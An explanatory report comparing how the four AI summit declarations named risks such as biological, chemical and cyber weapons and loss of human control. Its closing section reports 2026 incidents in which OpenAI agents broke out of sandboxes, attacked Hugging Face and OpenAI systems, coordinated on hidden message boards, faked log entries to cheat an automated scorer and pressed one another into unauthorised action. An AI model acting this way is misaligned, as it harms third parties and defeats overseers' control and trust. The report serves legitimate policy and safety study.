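# How the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi changed the risks they named

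## The four summits, their documents and how to read them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence and endorse a joint text. The first four were held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva will host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

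None of the texts is legally binding, but they are probably the best public record of which AI dangers a large group of governments will name together. That record changed a good deal in a little over two years. The signatories at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, while those in New Delhi named no catastrophic risk.

Diplomats call this kind of text an outcome document. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the one from Bletchley, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three from Seoul. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives the wording and signatories of the Paris document, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's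 *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the same for New Delhi.

| Summit | Dates | Host | Outcome documents | Signatories | China | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Signed | Both signed |
| AI Seoul Summit, leaders | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent on AI safety science | 10 countries and the EU | Not on the list | Both signed |
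| AI Seoul Summit, ministers | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Not on the list | Both signed |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union (first count, February 2025) | Signed | Neither signed |
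| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, or New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026; 91 on 24 February | Signed | Both signed |

The last columns show that China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not at Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom signed at every summit except Paris.

Seoul needs two rows because leaders and ministers endorsed different texts on different days. In their short, general declaration, the leaders name no particular danger. Their annexed statement covers cooperation between AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The detailed language on risk is all in the ministers' statement. All ten of the leaders' countries also endorsed that statement, as did seventeen others. Compared with the Bletchley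 list, the ministers' list lacks Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand. The phrase "Seoul said" can be slightly misleading, because ministers, rather than presidents and prime ministers, endorsed the summit's strongest language.

Some documents from the summits are not outcome documents in this sense. The UK issued its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) on its own authority as host, so it is evidence of what the British government thought but only weak evidence of what anyone else thought. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Seoul leaders noted in their declaration, are promises by companies.

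Counts of signatories vary for the last two summits because countries kept joining after they closed and compilers do not all count the same things. For Paris, ThePrint, an Indian news site, gave 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union. Digital Watch's list also has 58 numbered countries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. The list then gives 15 organisations, including the UN, the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po.

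Endorsements of the New Delhi declaration are easier to count. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the text when India released it on Saturday 21 February. ThePrint (2026) identified the organisations as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian embassy's list has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it presumably dates from between the two reports.

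According to a footnote, the Paris statement covers "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the approach of earlier summits. The Bletchley and Seoul texts do not state this limit, so the footnote is the clearest evidence that the series left out military AI deliberately. The lack of a passage on autonomous weapons, at Paris or before it, is therefore not evidence that governments had stopped worrying about them. The summits could and did discuss the misuse of civil systems, such as a terrorist using a commercial chatbot to plan an attack.

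### How governments write a summit text

No permanent body runs the series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), describes an improvised arrangement in which each host shapes the summit around its own priorities, and "sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of government, negotiate. They wrote before the Paris summit and argued for a more formal structure, but they drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, so their account of the working method is probably sound. The host drafts the text, other governments comment, and the host revises it until enough of the governments it wants will sign.

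Most of this happens in private, but the European Union leaves written records because the European Commission seeks member states' approval before endorsing even a non-binding text on the Union's behalf.

The documentary record is fullest for Seoul. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission showed drafts of all three texts to a working party of national officials on 8 May 2024 and invited written comments. By 13 May, eight days before the summit, the Commission had versions that took those comments into account. Council officials proposed letting negotiators adjust the wording after that, provided they did not change the "substance and intent of the EU positions". The procedure was rushed because the organisers had told the Commission only at a late stage that they wanted any documents signed.

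The timing at Bletchley had been just as tight. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023) records a single vote, held from 27 to 30 October, in which member states approved both negotiating the text and endorsing it. The vote closed two days before the summit.

For Paris, EU member states finished voting on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the opening. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all of them voted in favour, although Italy reserved its position on joining one initiative in the text, citing a lack of detail. A day later, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to delegations with what the Council's secretariat described as a minor update to the title. That version differs little from the final one. It still gave the number of participating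 countries as "XX" and did not name the founding members of a public-interest AI platform. A sentence about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance was later replaced by one that takes note of discussions in other forums. The paragraph on trust and safety, where the Paris signatories dealt with risk, is the same in both versions.

New Delhi followed a similar course. The EU's part began with a notice of 15 January 2026, the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February delegations had a draft labelled "revised", the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). Apart from a few slips of grammar, its wording matches the text India published eleven days later, though it had "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsing countries' names. The same text went forward for endorsement on 13 February in the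 Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). During the summit, Time still reported that few details of the declaration were available and that India's technology minister expected at least 70 signatories.

What the papers rarely reveal is who struck out what. The general logic is simple enough. A signature is voluntary, so a government that dislikes a phrase can threaten to stay away, and the host must then choose between the phrase and the signature. Hosts want long lists, and so wording that a wanted signatory rejects usually goes. (This is an inference from the incentives more than something anyone has measured.)

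The host probably gave way in New Delhi too. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) points to the omission of "inclusivity", the summits' word for wider access to AI, its benefits and its governance. It also points to the renaming of a proposed "AI Safety Commons", which the final text calls the "Trusted AI Commons". The briefing comes from a consultancy and is not a record of the talks. The new name was already in the draft of 10 February, so whoever wanted the change got it before then. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, so the host there either did not give way or did not give way enough.

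### The terms

The key term in the Bletchley declaration is "frontier AI". The UK government's definition for the summit, as quoted by the law firm White & Case, covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In the declaration, the signatories added narrow systems that could do comparable harm, so a program built only to design proteins could also count as frontier AI. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, what it covers changes as models improve. The Seoul texts use the term without redefining it, and the Paris and New Delhi texts do not use it.

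A risk domain is an area in which harm from AI would occur, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or disinformation. Misuse and loss of control are instead ways that harm can come about. Misuse is a person deliberately causing harm with the help of an AI system. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its overseers' intent in ways they cannot correct. The Bletchley Declaration puts this more mildly, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

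The two sets of terms classify the same risks in different ways. A cyberattack could be misuse, if a criminal directs the system, or loss of control, if the system breaks into a network its operators never meant it to touch. This report still tracks the emphasis on loss of control as it does for the risk domains, because governments have tended to list it alongside them.

### Five grades of emphasis

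Whether a text mentions a danger is too blunt a question. A word in a long list is not worth much, and a definition with a deadline is worth quite a lot. The comparison therefore uses five grades:

1. Absent: the signatories do not name the risk, even by a plain synonym.
2. Mentioned: they name it, but give it no more weight than its neighbours.
3. Singled out for concern: they express particular worry or urgency about it.
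4. Defined as a capability: they describe what an AI system would have to be able to do for the danger to be real.
5. Attached to a dated task: they undertake to do something about it by a stated date or event.

A risk gets the highest grade it reaches anywhere in a document. It can reach a higher grade without meeting a lower one, since governments could set a deadline for work on a danger they have never defined.

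One sentence of the Bletchley Declaration is a good test case: "We are especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The rest of the sentence adds cases "where frontier AI systems may amplify risks such as disinformation".

Cybersecurity and biotechnology both reach the third grade here, because the signatories say they are "especially concerned" about them, but neither reaches the fourth. "Biotechnology" is the name of a field, and the signatories do not specify whether they are worried about a system that designs a new pathogen, helps a beginner grow an existing one, or does something else. The signatories also set no deadline. The only future date in the declaration is in the hope of "meeting again in 2024", which has no task attached.

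Disinformation also gets the third grade, but less firmly. The verb is the same, but frontier AI appears only as something that may make an existing problem worse.

Loss of control is harder to grade because the sentence does not name it. But "such risks" refers back to an earlier sentence about misuse and issues of control, so the special concern covers it and the third grade seems right. A keyword search of the sentence would have missed this. Chemical weapons do not appear anywhere in the declaration. Employment is not in this sentence either, but it appears earlier among the areas of daily life in which the signatories see significant risks, so it counts as mentioned for the document as a whole.

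The scale measures wording that all the signatories would accept in public, so it cannot show what any one government feared in private or heard from its intelligence services. If a risk falls from the third grade to absent, the governments may have stopped worrying about it, but one of them may instead have objected to the wording, or the host may have wanted the summit to focus on something else. The number of signatories also affects the wording, because ten countries and the EU can agree on sharper language than 88 signatories can.

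A long list of signatures can count against a text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made this case about New Delhi in Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. She took American support, after the refusal in Paris, as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. The signature alone cannot establish that motive. Hindustan Times took the same broad support as a sign that practical barriers to using AI had at last become a central concern.

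Press coverage is no substitute for the declaration's wording. The same report in Dawn describes the New Delhi signatories as striking a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens. The journalist supplied those examples, none of which appear in the declaration. It refers only to "potential security aspects".

### Three tests of cause

There are many explanations for the changes between summits, and most rely on some event having happened before the wording changed. Three tests help rule out the weak ones.

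One test is whether the wording was settled before the supposed cause. The Paris statement's paragraph on risk was already in the text that EU governments approved on 6 February 2025, so nothing said on stage on 10 or 11 February can have produced it. This test is easy to apply and fairly decisive for ruling out particular events. It is much weaker for ruling out attitudes, because drafters who expect an objection can trim a text weeks before anyone raises it.

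A change may also have originated with the host. If it was already in the host's first draft, there is no need to look for an outsider who demanded it. Comparing summits that had a host in common helps here, because the UK hosted Bletchley and then co-hosted Seoul, while India co-hosted Paris and then hosted New Delhi alone. But first drafts seldom become public. The New Delhi draft of 10 February was already a revision, and how far it differed from the original is unknown.

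The remaining test is who signed and who refused. China accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so China's absence from the Seoul lists is poor evidence that it will not sign texts about catastrophe. A refusal shows that a government found something unacceptable, but not what. It also makes that government an unlikely source for the final wording, unless the host made concessions in the hope of winning its signature. Some governments also changed between summits. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives ran Bletchley but were out of office by the time of Paris, and a new US administration took over three weeks before the Paris summit, so the United States signed at Seoul under one president and declined at Paris under another.

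## Biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattack

The Bletchley signatories listed cybersecurity first and biotechnology second among the fields in which AI especially worried them. Six months later in Seoul, ministers defined the biotechnology risk fairly exactly, extended the definition to chemical weapons and left out cyberattack. The Paris and New Delhi texts mention none of these dangers.

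| Danger | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Singled out for concern, as "biotechnology" | Attached to a dated task | Absent | Absent |
| Chemical weapons | Absent | Attached to a dated task | Absent | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Singled out for concern, as "cybersecurity" | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The top grade for Seoul is a little generous. The ministers planned to have proposals on severe risks ready for the Paris summit, but they called this only an "ambition".

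### From a field of science to a kind of attacker

People at Bletchley discussed misuse in more detail than the declaration suggests. Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired a session on it on 1 November. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of that day's sessions, records a point from the discussion that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The declaration does not mention chemical weapons, specify a kind of attacker or indicate how much the models would help. The session can hardly have influenced the declaration, because EU member states had finished approving the text two days earlier.

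ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported at the time that some observers wanted the declaration to be more specific. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, was closer to what came next. It treated misuse as mainly a matter of non-state actors and identified biosecurity as an area of common focus in international governance.

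The Seoul ministers settled on much the same focus. In paragraph 1.3 of their statement, which the Australian government published in full, they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring, using or delivering chemical or biological weapons.

The word "meaningfully" sets a minimum level of help. Making a task "slightly easier", as the Bletchley session put it, would probably fall below that level, as would providing a fact that anyone can find in a textbook. But the ministers did not say how to measure meaningful help or what to compare it with. The comparison matters because a model that greatly helps a person working alone may add almost nothing if that person has a search engine.

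"Non-state actors" covers terrorists, criminals and lone individuals but not governments, so help that a model gave to a national weapons laboratory would not meet the definition. This gap matters less than it seems to, because the ministers also reaffirmed the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which forbid states to have such weapons. They also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. That resolution also covers "means of delivery", so the drafters may well have taken both that phrase and "non-state actors" from it. If they did, they left out its third class of weapon, nuclear. Perhaps they thought that the main obstacle to a nuclear bomb is getting the material, which a language model cannot supply, but this is a guess.

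Chemical weapons needed a mention of their own because "biotechnology", however loosely one reads it, does not stretch to a nerve agent.

The mention of delivery widens the definition. To work as a weapon, a toxic substance has to reach its victims, which is a separate engineering problem from making it. A model that was useless at chemistry and biology could still count if it gave meaningful help with delivery.

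The ministers also wanted capabilities assessed "in context and without appropriate mitigations". This matters because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. There was good reason not to rely on safeguards. Two days before the ministers endorsed the statement, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) published tests of five widely used language models. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to make a model ignore its safeguards.

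It is harder to decide which mitigations are appropriate for models that anyone can download and retrain. In October 2026 AISI reported on one candidate, keeping dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models. It found the method effective and selective, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

### Three hard cases

The ministers put no limit on the attacker's skill, whereas the Bletchley session had talked of less sophisticated people. The ministers' definition therefore covers a trained chemist in an extremist group who could make a weapon unaided and uses a model only to work faster, provided the time saved is large enough to be meaningful. Speeding up the work is a way of "advancing" it, to use the ministers' word. Saving an afternoon presumably would not count, while cutting two years to two months probably would, if only because the police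 would have so much less time to find out. AISI's testers seem to have thought that both novices and experts mattered, since they wrote some questions in the style of novices looking for information and others in the style of experts hoping to accelerate their work. The definition would not apply if the same chemist worked for a government.

A model that does well in examinations is a less obvious case. AISI put more than 600 chemistry and biology questions to its five models, and most of them did about as well as human experts, who had doctorates or relevant work experience, access to web search and up to an hour for each question. AISI acknowledged that this tested knowledge retrieval, and a person who has an expert's answer can still fail in the laboratory. AISI said it was also running randomised trials to find out how much access to a model improves what people can do. The Seoul definition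 calls for evidence from trials like these, which compare people who have the model with people who do not, so a high score on the questions justifies little more than running such a trial.

The last case involves a general coding model that knows little biology but can rebuild a specialist biological tool from a published paper. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether leading coding agents can do this, because the ability would affect attempts to control access to the specialist tools. The coding model would help an attacker indirectly, through the tool it rebuilds. The ministers wrote of a "model or system" and did not require the assistance to be direct, so the coding model appears to count. But on that reading almost any capable general-purpose model is a potential assistant, and only the word "meaningfully" separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

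The definition therefore describes the kind of danger well but is weak on the amount, which was supposed to come from the thresholds that the ministers promised in the same statement.

### The missing cyberattack

The word "cyber" does not occur in any of the three Seoul texts. The ministers came closest when they listed "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks" among the things to consider when assessing a model, but that phrase refers to attacks on the model itself. The UK government's announcement of the result, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, does not include cyberattack in its two examples of severe risk, help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported the same two examples.

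The ministers left out cyberattack but did not rule it out. They wrote that severe risks "could" arise from the capabilities they named, which does not imply that the list is complete. They also wanted to guard against the "full spectrum" of AI risks and included foreseeable misuses among their criteria. A government could have proposed a cyber threshold afterwards without contradicting the statement. But it would have had to argue for one from scratch, whereas 27 countries and the EU already supported the case for a biological threshold.

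No participant or analyst seems to have explained the omission in public, so any account of it is conjecture.

The evidence may explain this. In the tests that AISI published on 20 May 2024, the models matched experts in chemistry and biology but were poor at hacking. The best of them solved more than half of a set of 83 security puzzles for high-school students but made little progress on 12 for university students. These results gave more reason to worry about biology than about cyberattack.

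This explanation has two problems. Drafts of the statement had been circulating since 8 May, before the results were published, although British officials, as co-hosts, could have known the results earlier. The bigger problem is that the models did badly on autonomy too. The better ones completed only 20–40% of software tasks that take an expert less than an hour, and none of the tasks that take several hours. Yet the ministers named a model's "autonomous replication" as a possible severe risk, which they should have left out if poor performance was enough to keep a danger off the list.

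The reason may instead have been legal, though this better explains why the ministers included biological and chemical weapons than why they left out cyberattack. Governments had already banned both kinds of weapon, so the ministers had treaties to cite and no signatory had to give anything up. Cyberattack has no comparable ban, and naming it could have embarrassed the several signatories that conduct offensive cyber operations. But a clause limited to non-state actors would have avoided most of that embarrassment, and nearly all the signatories had accepted cybersecurity as a special concern at Bletchley.

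The UK government says China's representatives took part in the Seoul discussions. But China is unlikely to have caused the change in wording, because it did not sign the Seoul statement and had already accepted Bletchley's wording on cybersecurity.

### Two meanings of "security"

The only risk domain the Paris signatories named was information integrity, so they left out both weapons and cyberattack. But the research organisation RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, held a workshop on biological risk alongside the summit on 11 February 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop, which about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions attended.

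RAND's summary of the project, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, argues that norms such as the Biological Weapons Convention took shape before current AI and are not well suited to the problems AI raises. This criticism also applies to Seoul, where ministers had relied on those norms. A meeting of 25 invited specialists is evidence that specialists remained interested, but it is weak evidence about their governments.

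The word "security" came back in New Delhi. In the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and want a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects". This is probably not a return to Bletchley's concern about cybersecurity, because "security" can mean either protecting an AI system from attack or preventing attacks that people make with one.

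If a thief tricks a bank's customer chatbot into revealing account details, the bank has failed to protect its AI system. But a thief could also use another company's chatbot to plan a break-in at the bank. Every AI system involved could be secure and working properly, so better protection for the bank's chatbot would not prevent the break-in.

The Bletchley summit covered attacks made with AI and attacks on AI in separate sessions. Champagne's session dealt with the first, while participants in a session on developers' duties called better cybersecurity a "foundational measure" for the companies themselves, according to the UK government. The two kinds of attack can overlap. Someone who attacks a model by jailbreaking it may want to misuse it against somebody else, and a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

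"Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting the systems. "Potential security aspects" could cover attacks made with AI, but it is so vague that it could cover almost anything else too, so cyberattack counts as absent.

Test results have since made that silence look odd. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put models' average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In July AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero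 Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent real attacks, assisted by AI, on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

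The December test has limits because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network was small and had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But AISI thought the figures probably understate what the models can do.

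Most of this evidence also came too late to count against the New Delhi text, which governments endorsed in February 2026. But the figures from December 2025 were available, and the British government signed the text even though its own institute had produced them.

The later results would have suited the work ministers planned in Seoul, because the ministers wanted severe risks judged without mitigations and AISI ran its December test with the safeguards off. But a cyber version of paragraph 1.3 would also have required evidence about how models help non-state actors. Help Net Security noted that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

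## Loss of human control over AI systems

In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "prevent misuse and issues of control". The phrase "loss of control", which summaries often attribute to the declaration, does not appear in the text that the UK government published.

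The British government used stronger language a week later. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November, the technology minister Paul Scully reported that people at the summit had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". He also put loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all".

Scully was describing the views of attendees, who included companies and civil society groups as well as governments. He added that they disagreed about which risks should come first. His statement is good evidence that British ministers took loss of control seriously, but it does not show that China or Brazil would have endorsed the phrase.

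"Loss of control" means that people had control of a system and no longer have it. An "issue of control" could mean that too, but it could also mean a problem the owner can quickly fix, such as a shop's chatbot promising refunds the owner never authorised. The signatories did not specify how serious an issue has to be, or whether it matters that someone can still correct it.

They also did not specify whose intent they meant. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, a refusal follows the developer's intent but not the user's. The *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made a related point about the research, that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined".

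The signatories used stronger language later in the same paragraph, where they wrote that catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional". Misuse is deliberate, so unintentional catastrophe presumably includes failures of control. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it doesn't mention an AI takeover. The drafters may have liked the wording because governments that feared a takeover could read the text as covering it, while those that thought the idea absurd could sign without conceding anything.

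### Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement

Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was much more exact. In paragraph 1.4, ministers recognised that a severe risk could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this, for example, by circumventing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval or permission. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready before Paris for all the severe risks, so loss of control rose from the third grade of emphasis at Bletchley to the fifth at Seoul.

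A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Most locksmiths, for example, have the capability to burgle a house, but hardly any have the propensity. In the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers mentioned only capability, which makes sense because the terrorist supplies the motive. A system can evade oversight without any human wrongdoer, so its propensities matter too.

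Testers can find out whether a model is able to disable its monitoring by asking it to try. To find out whether it tends to do so, they have to give it a different task and watch what it does, preferably many times, since they could easily miss behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs.

The ministers wrote "capability or propensity", so a model needs only one of the two to qualify. A model that could disable its monitoring but never has would qualify, and so, oddly, would one that keeps trying but is too weak to succeed. But the ministers proposed to define only the "capabilities" that could pose severe risks in the work they hoped to finish before the Paris summit. They listed propensities among the things to consider when assessing a model but set no date for defining them, even though propensities are the harder half of the problem. This may just be loose drafting.

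Safeguard circumvention occurs when an AI system gets around a barrier that people set up to limit it. For example, a company might run an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, and block its access to the internet. If the agent finds a fault in the block and uses it to get online, it has circumvented a safeguard. In a jailbreak, a person circumvents the safeguard.

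Deception means causing someone to believe something false, as when an agent reports that it ran a safety check it had skipped. Manipulation means steering people by bypassing their judgement. An agent that invented an emergency to get a tired engineer to switch off its monitoring would be doing both. This category is hard to apply because mistakes don't count as either, and a false report looks much the same whether or not it served a purpose.

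Replication means that a system copies itself to another computer and runs there. Adaptation means that it changes itself or its methods to keep going in new conditions, for instance by moving to a different server when someone shuts down the old one. The ministers' statement covers these only when they happen without human approval, so a backup copy ordered by an engineer does not count. Computer Weekly reported that this part of the statement covers systems that "act otherwise autonomously" without permission, but the ministers' wording is narrower. It does not cover an agent that books a flight without asking, because the agent has not copied itself or evaded anyone's oversight.

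After naming the danger, the ministers hedged by noting "the importance of gathering further empirical data" on systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities". They had not asked for more data in the paragraph on weapons. Asking for it here was reasonable in May 2024, when the models that AISI tested were still poor at working on their own.

The request for more data weakens the paragraph as a claim about what AI systems could already do. It weakens the case for acting much less, because in the same sentence the ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of these systems. Their one example of a safeguard, "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", is a little circular, because the danger they had just described was a system that evades human oversight.

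### Silence in Paris and New Delhi

Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi text names loss of human control as a risk. The Paris statement, as given by Digital Watch, does not contain the words "control" or "oversight". Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", but this does not necessarily mean they adopted what ministers had agreed in Seoul. The New Delhi text, as given by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "control", "oversight", "risk" or "safety".

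There is a reasonable argument for leaving out loss of control. Governments can attend to only so many dangers, and a warning about a hypothetical one may distract from harm that is already happening. If the danger does not appear, people will take the next warning less seriously. One expert made a similar argument in reactions to Bletchley collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. The expert thought deepfakes and biased training data were more urgent than "possible, but still distant" risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. However, no signatory seems to have publicly used this argument to defend the omissions in Paris or New Delhi.

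Thin evidence is a good reason to describe a risk cautiously but a poor reason to leave it out, and the Seoul statement is the best example. Ministers there had evidence that was just as thin, or thinner, but they still named the loss of human control, wrote that it "could" arise and asked for more data. This took one paragraph, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed it.

Lack of evidence also doesn't explain why the drafters dropped biological weapons and cyberattacks along with loss of control. Testers could measure those two dangers better, and AISI had recorded steep progress by AI models on cyber tasks by the time of New Delhi.

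### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Some of the data the ministers wanted became available in the months after the New Delhi summit. It came too late to be a fair basis for criticizing what governments signed there or in Paris, but it is a good test of the Seoul categories.

The most fully documented incidents involve OpenAI's agents, which repeatedly took actions on real computer systems that no person had authorised. OpenAI describes them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

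The earliest cases came from training. On 8 May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplies software packages. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another in that service. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Other agents found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed, and used them to create a repository and a small web application on its site.

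The successful break-out is a clear case of safeguard circumvention. The failed attempt on 8 May also fits the ministers' definition, but only because they wrote capability or propensity, and the agent showed the propensity without the capability. The web application was not replication, because it only relayed internet traffic and did not contain a copy of the model.

The next case began on 26 June, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Agents gained administrator rights over the package service and created a lasting account. The next day, staff traced an alert to the test, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service offline. This too was safeguard circumvention, although the system belonged to OpenAI. The agents also forged a credential, but this deceived software, and the Seoul ministers were concerned with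 human oversight.

OpenAI closed that route, wiped the messages and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which had signed the Paris statement. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also got into OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

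METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, though they should all have been isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Each had been assigned to break into a particular program by a particular route, but this was impossible for many of the programs. Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

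The attack on Hugging Face fits safeguard circumvention best, and it is strong evidence of propensity. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. METR found that they often noted in their reasoning, the text that a model generates as it works, that the attack was out of scope, and then joined in. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined quickly. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" in reasoning that OpenAI published.

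But the tendency to compromise infrastructure depended heavily on the set-up. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. When the company later repeated the test with the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software, it found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. This complicates the Seoul ministers' plan to judge severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". A system's standing instructions can be seen as a mitigation or as part of the system, so the same model could look very dangerous or fairly safe depending on which view the tester takes.

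The agents' behavior only partly fits the risk of manipulation and deception. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries. All the faked entries that METR found were small trials. Wherever the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, which did not read the transcripts, and never a person. The closest any agent came to deceiving a human was submitting a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a false, harmless-looking description. When another agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, other agents objected that this would be social engineering, and they dropped the idea.

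Agents did put pressure on each other. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. The ministers wrote of human oversight and human approval, so this is not manipulation in their sense. It does suggest that they were right to specify "human", because an agent can treat another agent's message as permission.

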